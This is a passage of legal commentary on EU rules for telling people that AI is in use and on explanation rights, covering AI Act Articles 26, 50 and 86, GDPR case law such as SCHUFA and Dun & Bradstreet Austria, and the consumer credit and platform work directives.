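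## Telling people and the public that AI is in use

A vendor writes instructions for the bank that buys its credit model, while the AI Act gives the borrower a much shorter notice that AI is involved, for example that software helps the bank assess loan applications. An explanation also gives the reasons for a result, such as two missed payments that raised her risk score. A bank can send everyone the same notice without knowing how its model reached any particular score, so notices are easy to provide even for the most opaque system. They still matter, because a borrower who doesn't know that software scored her has no reason to ask for an explanation or complain to an authority.

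Article 26 sets out the notices required for high-risk systems. Article 50 adds notices for chatbots, emotion recognition, deepfakes and some AI-written texts, whatever their risk class.

| Who gets the notice | Who owes it | When | Exceptions | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers and their representatives, Article 26(7) | Employer | Before using a high-risk system at work | None in the article | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
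| People subject to Annex III decisions, Article 26(11) | Deployer | No time set | Police uses follow a separate directive | 2 December 2027 |
| People who interact with AI, Article 50(1) | Provider | By the first interaction | Obvious cases; systems authorised by law for fighting crime, except public lines for reporting it | 2 August 2026 |
| People exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, Article 50(3) | Deployer | By the first exposure | Systems the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime | 2 August 2026 |
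| Audiences of deepfakes, Article 50(4) | Deployer | By the first exposure | Uses authorised by law for fighting crime; lighter duty for art and satire | 2 August 2026 |
| Readers of AI text on matters of public interest, Article 50(4) | Deployer | By the first exposure | Uses authorised by law for fighting crime; text with human review and editorial responsibility | 2 August 2026 |

### Workers, applicants and borrowers

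An employer that plans to use promotion software must first tell the affected workers and their representatives. If EU or national law sets a procedure for informing workers, the employer must follow it.

Article 26(11) requires notice to everyone else about whom an Annex III system makes, or helps to make, decisions. Because helping is enough, a lender must give notice even if an officer signs every refusal. The article sets no time or form for it. Under recital 93 the notice should include the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation, but a recital creates no duty, so a one-sentence notice without these details would probably comply. For police uses, the EU's directive on data protection in law enforcement applies instead, which lets member states delay or withhold information to protect an investigation.

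Some people will get no notice under Article 26(11) even after December 2027. If a provider classes its system as exempt under Article 6(3), the system is not high-risk and the duty does not apply. The duty also doesn't cover unchanged systems from before the cut-off, so a bank may never have to tell borrowers that it used an old model to score them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) confine the exemption for older systems to the high-risk duties, so people must still be told when they are interacting with an old chatbot.

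### Chatbots and AI agents

Under Article 50(1), providers must design interactive systems so that people are told they are dealing with AI. A shop that rents a chatbot does not have to notify its customers under this provision, because the software company must build the notice into the chatbot.

Most of the detail comes from the Commission's guidelines, which do not bind courts. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the Commission approved only the content on 20 July, and the guidelines would become applicable once it had formally adopted them in all languages. On 5 November, the download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), listed 23 of the EU's 24 official languages, all but Romanian. Any delay in formal adoption is unlikely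 to matter much, since authorities can follow a non-binding text at any time.

A provider can leave out the notice if a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person would find it obvious that they are dealing with AI. The European Commission wants to limit this exception to cases with almost no doubt. It accepts coding assistants for professional developers and characters in a single-player video game, but not an ordinary helpdesk chatbot. It rules out the exception if children, elderly people or other vulnerable users may have access and would find the system's nature less obvious. That restriction seems stricter than the article itself, and a provider could challenge it in court. Few will, because a notice at the top of a chat window is easy to add.

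The Commission also rejects some common forms of disclosure, such as a notice in the terms and conditions or the word "assistant" alone. One prominent notice at the start is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, including financial advice, complaints and companion apps. It also expects disclosure whenever a user asks whether they are talking to a machine.

In the Commission's view, AI agents that make bookings or negotiate for someone must also disclose whom they are acting for. This is sensible, because a hotel clerk who takes a booking from an agent needs to know who the guest is. But Article 50(1) only requires that people be informed that they are dealing with an AI system, so an authority that fined a provider for not disclosing the customer's identity would have a weak legal case.

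### Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation

Deployers must tell people when a system infers their emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as faces and voices, or uses such data to sort them into categories. The European Commission gives as examples a pop-up before a game that records players' emotions and a sign at every entrance to an exhibition room where cameras sort visitors by age group. The duty also applies if the deployer analyses recordings later.

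The notice only has to disclose that the system is operating, though data protection law may also require the deployer to give reasons for using it. Article 50 gives people no right to refuse. Visitors who object can stay out of an exhibition room where the system is in use, but it is much harder for them to avoid a train station.

A shop that uses emotion recognition on customers has had to tell them so since August 2026, but the high-risk rules for the same system will not apply until December 2027.

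### Deepfakes and AI-written texts

The Act defines a deepfake as an AI-generated or manipulated image, recording or video that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Deployers must label it so that people can see or hear the disclosure without special tools. The European Commission counts anything that could plausibly exist as "existing", so an advertiser would have to label an invented but realistic customer who praises a product, but not a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower. This interpretation serves the aim of preventing deception, but it stretches the meaning of "existing".

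The disclosure rules are lighter for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, and the disclosure must not spoil the work. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, notes that no detailed guidance exists on what such a disclosure should look like.

The largest gap concerns private individuals. Someone who makes a deepfake of a politician in a purely personal capacity and posts it on social media is not a deployer and does not have to label it. The final guidelines exclude personal deepfakes on social media, although Garina thought the draft might cover individuals who publicly spread deepfakes on matters of public interest. A platform that only hosts the video is not a deployer either, though the EU's Digital Services Act may require the largest platforms to label it. Much political deception could therefore circulate without anyone having to label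 it under Article 50.

The duty to label text applies to deployers who publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Commission includes health advice, storm warnings and a listed company's reports to investors. It excludes novels, most advertising and chatbot answers that only the user can see.

### Marks that software can read

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-made. The two main techniques are metadata and watermarks. Metadata is a record attached to the file, which the provider can sign digitally so that tampering can be detected. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself, such as tiny changes to pixels or a slight bias in the choice of words. Taking a screenshot of an image removes its metadata but often leaves the watermark.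 Rewriting a text can destroy its watermark, and a short text has little room for one.

The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Because people can't see the mark without checking for it, providers must also make a means of detection available. Article 50(5) requires providers to inform people by the time of first exposure, which makes little sense for a hidden mark, so the European Commission treats the moment when someone checks the content as the first exposure.

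Spelling corrections, noise reduction and other standard editing need no mark, and the Commission treats AI translations the same way. Summaries and substantive rewrites need one. The marking duty excludes source code, very short outputs such as image captions, and some technical outputs that stay within a company.

Providers of generators that were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. The extension covered only this duty, so an older chatbot that also makes pictures had to identify itself as AI from August. Nobody has to go back and mark or label images, audio or video from before 2 August. For texts on matters of public interest, the labelling duty depends on the date of publication, so a newspaper that publishes an old AI draft today must label it unless the editorial exception applies. Because so much unmarked material is already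 in circulation, a missing mark is weak evidence that something was made without AI.

### The code of practice and its signatories

The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, published on 10 June 2026, is a voluntary guide to marking and labelling. Six independent experts led the drafting, which involved more than 187 participants, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The code has one section for providers and another for deployers. It does not cover the notices for chatbots or emotion recognition.

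The law firm Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that no single technique meets all four legal requirements, so providers who sign must generally use both signed metadata and a watermark. The rules are simpler for plain text, which cannot carry embedded metadata. Signatories must also offer detection tools, generally free of charge, and make watermark detection work across providers by 2 February 2027. Deployers can use a standard EU icon as their label. Garina points out that there are no accepted benchmarks yet, so providers will at first test their marks by their own methods. Until authorities can run a common test, they will find it hard to dispute a company's claim that its watermark is robust.

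The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed in July that the code is an adequate way to show compliance. Authorities will therefore mainly check whether signatories follow it. This is weaker than the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard, and Faegre Drinker stresses that the code is not a safe harbour. The code still helps the single market, because signatories can rely on the same measures in all 27 countries. Companies that don't sign must justify their own methods, and the Commission warns that different national authorities will assess them individually.

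The European Commission's (2026) list of signatories had 266 names on 18 November, up from about 190 at the end of July. The provider section had 103 signatories and the deployer section had 219, so 56 organisations had signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed as providers. Amazon, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI are not on the list, but this does not mean that they are breaking the law.

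Uptake among deployers is narrower than the total suggests, because fourteen of the signatures come from local offices of two advertising networks, McCann and Universal Media, in south-eastern Europe. Several Greek and Lithuanian news sites have signed, but few large publishers have. They have less reason to sign, because the Commission lets media companies rely on their existing editorial procedures.

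National market surveillance authorities enforce most of Article 50, and the maximum fines are the same as for breaches of the high-risk rules. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* sets out who can impose these fines but mentions no cases. Early enforcement was likely to be patchy because many countries were late in appointing their authorities. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, mentions investigations into platforms such as X over deepfakes, but connects them with the Digital Services Act and the new ban on intimate images, not with missing labels.

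### The public database

In addition to notices given to individuals, Articles 49 and 71 create a database that the Commission runs and anyone can search. Before selling a system on the Annex III list, the provider must register itself and the system. The entry includes the system's purpose, a short description of its data and operating logic, the countries where it is available and the instructions for use. Public authorities must also register which systems they use, but private companies need not. A resident can therefore find out from the database that a city uses software to sort benefit claims, but not that a particular bank uses a credit model. Systems for critical infrastructure are registered nationally instead.

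Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a restricted section. Under *Article 49, EU AI Act*, only the Commission and certain national authorities can access it. Its entries leave out both the description of data and operating logic and the summary of the deployer's fundamental rights assessment.

Leaving an AI system out of the public database is easy to justify when an entry would help a suspect evade detection. The case is weaker for software that helps officials examine asylum claims, because knowing that it exists would hardly help anyone fabricate a claim. The asylum seeker should still receive an individual notice under Article 26(11), but journalists and charities, who might notice a pattern across many cases, have no public list to start from.

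In November 2025 the Commission proposed to save companies money by ending the registration of systems that providers class as exempt under Article 6(3). In the AI Omnibus, the legislators kept registration but shortened the form, and recital 22 calls registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability.

The legislators had the better argument. Without a register, an authority would have to guess which vendors to ask for their reasoning. The people affected get no notice under Article 26(11), so the register entry may be the only public sign that the system exists. Dropping registration would also have saved providers little, because they have to write the full assessment anyway. Still, without the provider's grounds in the entry, outsiders will struggle to show that a doubtful exemption is wrong.

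### An applicant, a caller and a reader

Suppose Elena applies in 2028 for an accounting job at a company in Milan that uses the Ghent company's ranking program. Under Article 26, the employer must tell her that she is subject to a high-risk system. However, Article 50(5), which requires notices to be clear and distinguishable, does not cover Article 26. The employer might argue that one sentence in its privacy policy is enough. An authority could well disagree, but it would have less legal text to rely on than in a case about a chatbot.

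The notice doesn't have to name the program either. If Elena knew the name, she could find the program in the EU database and read its instructions, including the accuracy figures. If the employer uses an older program that the high-risk rules don't cover, the Act doesn't require it to notify her. If a chatbot conducts the first interview, its maker must make sure it identifies itself as AI. Elena would then know she was talking to AI, but she might not know that other software had already ranked her.

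When someone calls a phone company to dispute a bill and an AI voice agent answers, the agent's provider must ensure that it says at the start that it is AI. The European Commission does not accept a distinctive tone alone as notice. Because the call is a complaint, the agent should probably repeat the notice if the call is long. If an employee takes over and uses AI suggestions to help the caller, no notice is required. If the software also infers from callers' voices that they are getting angry, the phone company itself must tell them it is using emotion recognition.

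The agent's voice is synthetic audio, so the provider must also mark it in a machine-readable format. The Commission allows an exception for live output that nobody records, if marking isn't technically feasible and people know they are hearing AI. Many phone companies record their calls, which would rule out the exception. The outcome is less clear if the phone company removes the spoken greeting to save time. Article 50(1) binds only the provider, so an authority would have to argue that the company had become a provider by modifying the agent and using it under its own name.

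The third case is a newspaper reporter who asks a language model to draft an article about a town council's decision. The article needs no label if she checks the facts against the minutes, her editor approves the substance and the publisher takes legal responsibility. The Commission also expects the publisher to make public who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them. The article needs a label if she only corrects the grammar, or if software substantially rewrites the text after the editor has approved it.

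Readers can't see how carefully the reporter checked the draft, and an authority would have to ask the newspaper. Readers can infer from the missing label only that someone claims to have reviewed the article, not that a person wrote it. The editorial exception covers only text, so if the reporter adds a realistic AI-generated picture of the council meeting, the newspaper must label the picture however thoroughly the editor has checked it. Readers may then see a label on the picture but none on the article, even though AI also produced the article's first draft.

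## Explanation rights in data protection and sector law

Elena learns from her AI Act notice that software assessed her application, but not why she ranked low. People who want reasons have so far relied mainly on the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, more than nine years before the AI Act's high-risk rules reach hiring and lending. The GDPR binds controllers, those who decide why and how to process personal data, whether or not they use AI. A bank that scores borrowers is usually a controller under the GDPR and a deployer under the AI Act.

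### What the GDPR provides

Four articles contain the relevant rules:

- Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.
- Article 22(2) makes exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.
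- Article 22(3) requires safeguards in the contract and consent cases. At a minimum, the person can ask for human intervention, put her point of view and contest the decision.
- Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to tell people that it makes such decisions, and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. It must do so when it collects the data, or within a month if it gets the data from someone else.
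- Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to the same information on request, at any time.

The word "explanation" appears in none of these articles, only in recital 71, under which the safeguards should include a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". The recital's examples of automated decisions are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human involvement.

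### The dispute over a right to explanation

In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would create a right to explanation, and newspapers repeated the claim. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi rejected it a year later in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*.

They distinguished between explaining how a system works in general and explaining a specific decision. A lender can tell every applicant what types of data its scoring system uses and how the score affects the interest rate. Explaining a specific decision means telling one applicant why she got her score and how much each piece of her data counted. Wachter and colleagues accepted that the GDPR requires the general information, which they called a "right to be informed". They denied that it requires reasons for specific decisions, on four grounds:

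1. Article 22(3) lists the minimum safeguards and leaves out explanation. A recital can resolve an ambiguity in an article but cannot create a rule, and they found no ambiguity to resolve.
2. The omission looked deliberate. The Parliament had wanted the right to an explanation in the article itself and the Council had wanted it in a recital, where it ended up.
3. Controllers owe the notices under Articles 13 and 14 before they have decided anything, so those notices can only describe the system.
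4. Article 15 uses the same words as Articles 13 and 14, so it should mean the same. It also refers to "envisaged consequences", an odd phrase for a decision that someone has already taken.

National practice under the 1995 directive, which preceded the GDPR, was similar. The directive gave people a right to know the logic of automated processing, and member states mostly read this as covering only how a system works in general.

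Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017), replied that the debate had started from the wrong article. They found the right in Articles 13 to 15, because information about the logic of a decision is an explanation, whatever it is called. The 1995 directive had required only "knowledge of the logic involved", and legislators later added the word "meaningful". In their view, the information has to be meaningful to its recipient, who usually has no technical training. It should at least enable her to use her other rights, for example to contest the decision or to work out whether she has a discrimination claim.

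They also disputed the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. Most models are deterministic, so the same data produces the same result. Anyone with a full account of the model and the applicant's data can therefore work out her result and the reasons for it. They found the drafting history inconclusive too, since the negotiators may have left explanation out of Article 22 because Articles 13 to 15 already covered it.

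The point about determinism holds for a complete account of a model, but loan applicants receive only a summary. The bank might tell them that it considers income, debts and payment history, and that missed payments usually count most. That summary can be true and still be useless to an applicant who was refused despite never missing a payment. Selbst and Powles recognised this problem and answered that such a summary is not meaningful to her, so the bank has not complied.

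Both sides accepted that people are entitled to some information about how a system works, so they were closer than the titles of their articles suggest. They disagreed about whether that information had to be enough for someone to understand her own result. The best argument against this requirement was that Articles 13 and 15 use identical words, and Article 13 applies before a bank, for example, has a result to explain. The best argument for it was that a right to contest a decision is worth little to someone who doesn't know the reasons for it.

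In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubted that an explanation would do much about the harms people feared from algorithms, partly because the law was unclear about when anyone could demand one.

### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first had to settle who takes an automated decision. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. When she asked the agency for the data it held on her, it disclosed her score and outlined how it calculates scores. It refused to say which factors it had used and how it had weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

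If the agency had been right, borrowers would have had nobody who could be asked to explain the score. The agency knew how it had calculated the score but said it had made no decision, and the lender, which had made the decision, did not know how the calculation worked.

The Court set out three conditions for Article 22(1) to apply: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. The agency's processing was clearly automated. The effects were significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. When a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

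Credit agencies therefore have to answer requests under Article 15(1)(h), and they may produce such scores only if one of the exceptions in Article 22(2) applies. The CJEU treated Article 22(1) as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. Wachter and colleagues had left open whether it was a prohibition or only a right to object.

The ruling depends heavily on what lenders do with the score. According to a 2023 analysis on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, the Court relied on the referring court's description of lending practice. If another agency's customers lent to four in ten people with low scores after looking at their bank statements, it would be doubtful that those lenders draw strongly on the score, and the agency could argue that it had made no decision. A refused borrower cannot easily find out how often lenders overrule a score, so she may not know whether she has a right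 against the agency.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the explanation must contain

The leading case on the content of an explanation began when a mobile operator refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a woman called CK in the judgment. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency, which had told CK only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", went to court and lost in October 2019.

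Even then CK got nothing more. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, considered that the agency had said enough. CK challenged this in the Vienna Administrative Court, whose expert drew up a list of what the agency should disclose:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value it had given her for each factor;
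- the ranges within which different data earned the same value.

To let CK check the answer, the expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Suspicion was reasonable because the agency had told CK that her credit standing was very good, yet the assessment it had made for the phone company led to a refusal.

The Vienna court asked the CJEU what information counts as meaningful. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU answered by examining the wording, context and purpose of Article 15(1)(h) in turn.

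The 24 language versions of the GDPR carry equal weight, but they differ in how they describe the information required by Article 15(1)(h). In French and Dutch it has to be useful, in Romanian relevant, and in Spanish and Polish significant. The English "meaningful" can mean either intelligible or valuable. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to satisfy all of them. It read "logic" similarly, noting that the Czech version refers to the procedure and the Polish version to the principles. Article 15(1)(h) therefore covers all relevant information about the procedure and principles by which a controller uses personal data to reach a result.

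Reading the provision in context, the Court also applied Article 12 of the GDPR to information about automated decisions. That article requires controllers to communicate in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible way, in plain language.

The Court decided the case on the purpose of the information, which it held is mainly to let people express their point of view and contest the decision under Article 22(3). It reasoned that they cannot do this properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. Citing recital 71, it concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result.

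The controller must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, so a general brochure about credit scoring is not enough. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is also insufficient, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court thereby rejected much of the expert's list as a form of explanation. The controller must provide an explanation even if its system is complicated, so a bank that cannot explain its model's decisions may have to choose another model or stop automating the decision.

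The Court also suggested that the Vienna court might find it enough for the agency to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. As a hypothetical example, the agency might have told her that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years.

Finally, the agency had to explain the difference between the good result it had reported to CK and the bad one behind the refusal. If it had never given her the profile it made for the phone company, she could obtain that profile through her ordinary right of access to her data.

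### Who won the argument?

The CJEU agreed with Selbst and Powles on most points. Like them, it placed the right to an explanation in Article 15, and it judged the information by whether it helps the person contest the decision. It also included the result of the decision, which Wachter and colleagues had excluded. Wachter and colleagues' point that a recital cannot create a right still stands, but it no longer matters much because the Court used recital 71 only to interpret an article.

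The timing problem partly remains. The Court held that the notices under Articles 13 and 14 and the right of access "form a whole", but a bank that is still collecting an applicant's data has no result to explain. The sensible reading is that the bank must explain how its system works before it makes the decision, and must also explain afterwards what the system did with the applicant's data. The Court did not need to rule on this, because CK already had her refusal.

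The level of detail the right covers is also unclear. The judgment requires that people be able to understand which of their data the controller used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must understand how the controller used that data. This addition fits the rest of the judgment, since explaining a procedure requires explaining how it treats the data, but the press release is not binding.

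The ruling is weakest on counterfactuals. A refusal usually has many of them, and the controller chooses which to disclose. Suppose CK would have passed if she had lived at her address longer, or if she had been ten years older. An agency that wants to avoid a dispute will mention the length of her stay, which she can change by waiting, rather than her age, which gives her a reason to object. The Court said only that a counterfactual explanation "could" be enough, and it reasoned that explanations are meant to let people contest decisions. A national court should therefore hesitate to accept a counterfactual that leaves out the factors most open to challenge.

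CK also has few ways to check whether an explanation is true. The Vienna court had worried that, without such a check, a controller could say anything. The CJEU pointed out that people can check their own data through the right of access, but correct data does not prove that the agency used it as described. The expert's list of other people's scores would have helped, but it would have included their personal data.

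### Trade secrets

SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet both invoked trade secrets. EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is secret, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula can easily qualify. Recital 63 of the GDPR protects trade secrets from the right of access, but this protection should not result in a refusal of all information.

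Austrian law generally denied access when it would endanger a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a provision because EU law requires the interests to be balanced case by case, and a member state may not fix the result in advance. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must hand the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

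The controller can therefore no longer decide alone that its trade secret outweighs a person's rights. Wachter and colleagues had expected trade secrets to curtail even the limited right they accepted, while Selbst and Powles had objected that nothing in the GDPR gave secrets priority. The Court's ruling is closer to Selbst and Powles's view, though it gives automatic priority to neither trade secrets nor the person's rights.

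The comment *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), on a European consumer law blog, calls the ruling a first step because consumers still cannot obtain the weighting of their data directly. This is somewhat too pessimistic, since the agency must give CK the explanation and send the authority only the part it claims is secret. Explanation and secrecy will often conflict little, because the formula is the most valuable secret and the Court does not regard a bare formula as an explanation. A counterfactual reveals much less than the formula. The risk that a competitor could collect thousands of counterfactuals and reconstruct the model from them is hardly a reason to refuse one to CK.

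Delay is a bigger problem. CK won her case in Austria in 2019, and the CJEU answered the Vienna court's questions in February 2025. Few people would pursue a €10 phone contract for that long. A controller that sends every request to the authority as a trade secret dispute could make most applicants give up, unless authorities deal with weak secrecy claims quickly.

### What stays outside

The right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR is tied to decisions based solely on automated processing. If a loan officer looks at the score, reads the file and then refuses the loan, the bank can argue that a person decided. The applicant can still get a copy of her data, but she has no clear right to the reasons for the refusal. *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* (Douglas, 2025) contrasts this with Article 86 of the AI Act, which covers the role of an AI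 system in a decision. Article 86 can therefore apply to some decisions made by a person, but only where EU law does not already provide the right.

A decision still falls under Article 22 if an officer merely signs what the software proposes. According to draft guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, which Selbst and Powles quote, human oversight must be more than a token gesture. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the available data.

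SCHUFA may help applicants here as well. If a bank's own officers follow its model in almost all cases, a court could treat the model's score as the decision, just as the Court treated the agency's score. This reading seems better because the Court defined a decision by its effect on the person, and an applicant whose refusal depends on a score is in the same position whether the score comes from an agency or from another department of the bank. The argument against it is that the Court wanted to close a gap between two companies, and no such gap exists when the bank produces the score itself.

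Elena's case is harder. Suppose the Ghent company's program ranks 400 applicants for the job in Milan, and a recruiter reads the top 40 applications and invites six people to an interview. If the applicant ranked 20th isn't invited, a human made that decision, so the GDPR probably gives that applicant no right to an explanation. Elena was ranked 300th, and nobody opened her application. The ranking was in effect an automatic rejection, and SCHUFA gives her a good argument that the employer must explain it. Neither applicant can tell from the rejection email whether a person read her application.

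Several other decisions fall outside the GDPR's explanation rights. A company refused a business loan has no claim, because the GDPR protects only natural persons. A person shown a different advertisement because of an automated profile has no claim either, unless the effect on her is significant. A separate directive covers police investigations. National law can also restrict the right of access to protect certain public interests, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate.

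A complete explanation gives a loan applicant grounds to correct an error, ask for human review or go to court, but it does not entitle the applicant to the loan. If the refusal is lawful and the bank explains it well, the bank has done everything Article 15 requires.

### Borrowers under the Consumer Credit Directive

For consumer loans, the EU has dropped the requirement that a decision be based "solely" on automated processing. Article 18 of Directive (EU) 2023/2225 on consumer credit applies whenever a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer takes the final decision. The comment on *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* links Article 18 to the CJEU's ruling for CK.

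Under Article 18, the borrower can ask for human intervention. The lender must then explain the assessment clearly and comprehensibly, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision, let the borrower give their point of view, and review the assessment and the decision if the borrower asks. A lender that refuses a loan must also tell the applicant that it used automated processing and how to contest the outcome.

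A loan applicant who has just returned from parental leave may have a credit score that reflects last year's low income. If an officer considers his file properly and refuses the loan, the GDPR probably gives the applicant no right to reasons. Under Article 18, however, he can learn that his income lowered the score, explain that he is back on full pay and have the bank reconsider.

The directive would not have helped CK. It covers consumer loans of up to €100,000, with exceptions such as mortgages, but an ordinary phone contract paid monthly is a service, not a loan. Her rights would still come from the GDPR.

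Lenders may also face the problem that the CJEU solved in SCHUFA, because Article 18 obliges the lender to explain the assessment, but the credit agency knows how it produced the score. A lender that buys scores will need a contract that requires the agency to supply enough information for that explanation. Otherwise the borrower may have to ask the lender about the loan and the agency about the score, under two different laws.

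Member states had to adopt national laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026. Because a directive depends on national law, a borrower in a country that misses the deadline can ask a court to interpret existing law in line with the directive, but generally cannot enforce Article 18 against the bank. Most of the directive fully harmonises national rules, so a lender operating in several countries should be able to use one procedure for explanations.

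### Couriers and drivers under the Platform Work Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2831 gives stronger rights to people who work through digital platforms, such as food couriers and drivers. Most of its rules on algorithms also cover self-employed people, which matters because platforms often dispute that their couriers are employees.

A platform must explain any decision that an automated system takes or supports. It must name a contact person with whom the courier can discuss the facts and reasons. For the most serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing payment, it must also give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect, without waiting for a request. The courier can ask for a review, and the platform must answer within two weeks. If the decision breached his rights, the platform must correct it within another two weeks or, if that is impossible, compensate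 him.

Suppose a delivery app's fraud detection flags a courier whose phone lost its signal on several trips. The directive requires a person to make any decision to suspend him. That human involvement could deprive him of an explanation under the GDPR, but the directive still entitles him to written reasons, and he can reply that the signal fails in a particular tunnel.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, so these rights are very new, and couriers in countries that missed the deadline face the same obstacle as borrowers. Member states may give platform workers stronger rights than the directive requires, so a platform operating across the EU may have to give fuller reasons in some countries than in others, whereas lenders face largely uniform rules.

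### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a wider package. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the package as meant to cut companies' compliance costs. Article 22 would become a list of cases in which controllers may take automated decisions. The amendment would also clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it. Online lenders could then automate refusals with less fear of breaking the law.

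EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that automated decisions could become the default in employment and credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality. Wider permission to automate would not end the duty to explain automated decisions, however, and might even bring more decisions under it. Another part of the Commission's proposal could do more damage to the right to an explanation, because it would let controllers refuse or charge for access requests that they consider abusive, including those made for purposes other than data protection. A controller could then tell a rejected applicant who wants an explanation because she suspects discrimination that this is not a data protection purpose.

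The legislators had not adopted the package by late October 2026. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the member states' first compromise text appeared to remove the changes to Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed a negotiating position, and White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported that talks with the Parliament were to follow. A change to Article 22 looks less likely than it did in 2025, but the Council and the Parliament can still bring it back in those talks. The original Article 22 applies until they adopt a new text.

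## The right to explanation in Article 86

The AI Act contains its own right to explanation. Under Article 86, people can obtain an explanation from a deployer when a decision was based on the output of a high-risk AI system, even if one of the deployer's employees took the decision. This is the only right in the Act that an affected person can enforce directly against a deployer. The article's wording leaves several basic questions open, including whether the right applies yet.

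### How the right entered the Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal gave affected persons no right to an explanation. According to AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), the Commission expected testing, risk management and human oversight to prevent most wrongful decisions, and the Act's transparency and traceability duties to help people seek redress for the rest. That was optimistic, because a rejected job applicant never sees the documentation those duties require.

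The Parliament added a right to explanation in June 2023, as Article 68c. *Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a study for Austria's social affairs ministry, compares that text with the final one and shows that the legislators narrowed the right considerably.

| | Parliament's Article 68c (2023) | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | All high-risk systems | Systems listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure |
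| Harms that count | Health, safety, fundamental rights, socio-economic well-being and other rights deriving from the Act | Health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Content of the explanation | The system's role, the main parameters of the decision and the related input data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Link to the provider's transparency duty in Article 13 | Yes | No |
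| Relation to the GDPR | Independent of the GDPR's rights | Applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the right |

The Parliament's version gave people a right "to request" an explanation, and a draft from February 2024 still used that verb. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 1. Why (not)* (2024) points out that such a right promises little, since anyone may already make a request of a company, and the company may ignore it. A court might have inferred a duty to answer, because a right to ask is pointless without one. The final text removes this uncertainty by giving people a right "to obtain" an explanation.

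### Who can claim an explanation

The AI Omnibus did not change Article 86. Under the current text, AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can claim an explanation if:

- a deployer has taken a decision about them on the basis of an AI system's output;
- the system is high-risk and on the Annex III list, other than under critical infrastructure;
- the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way;
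- they consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

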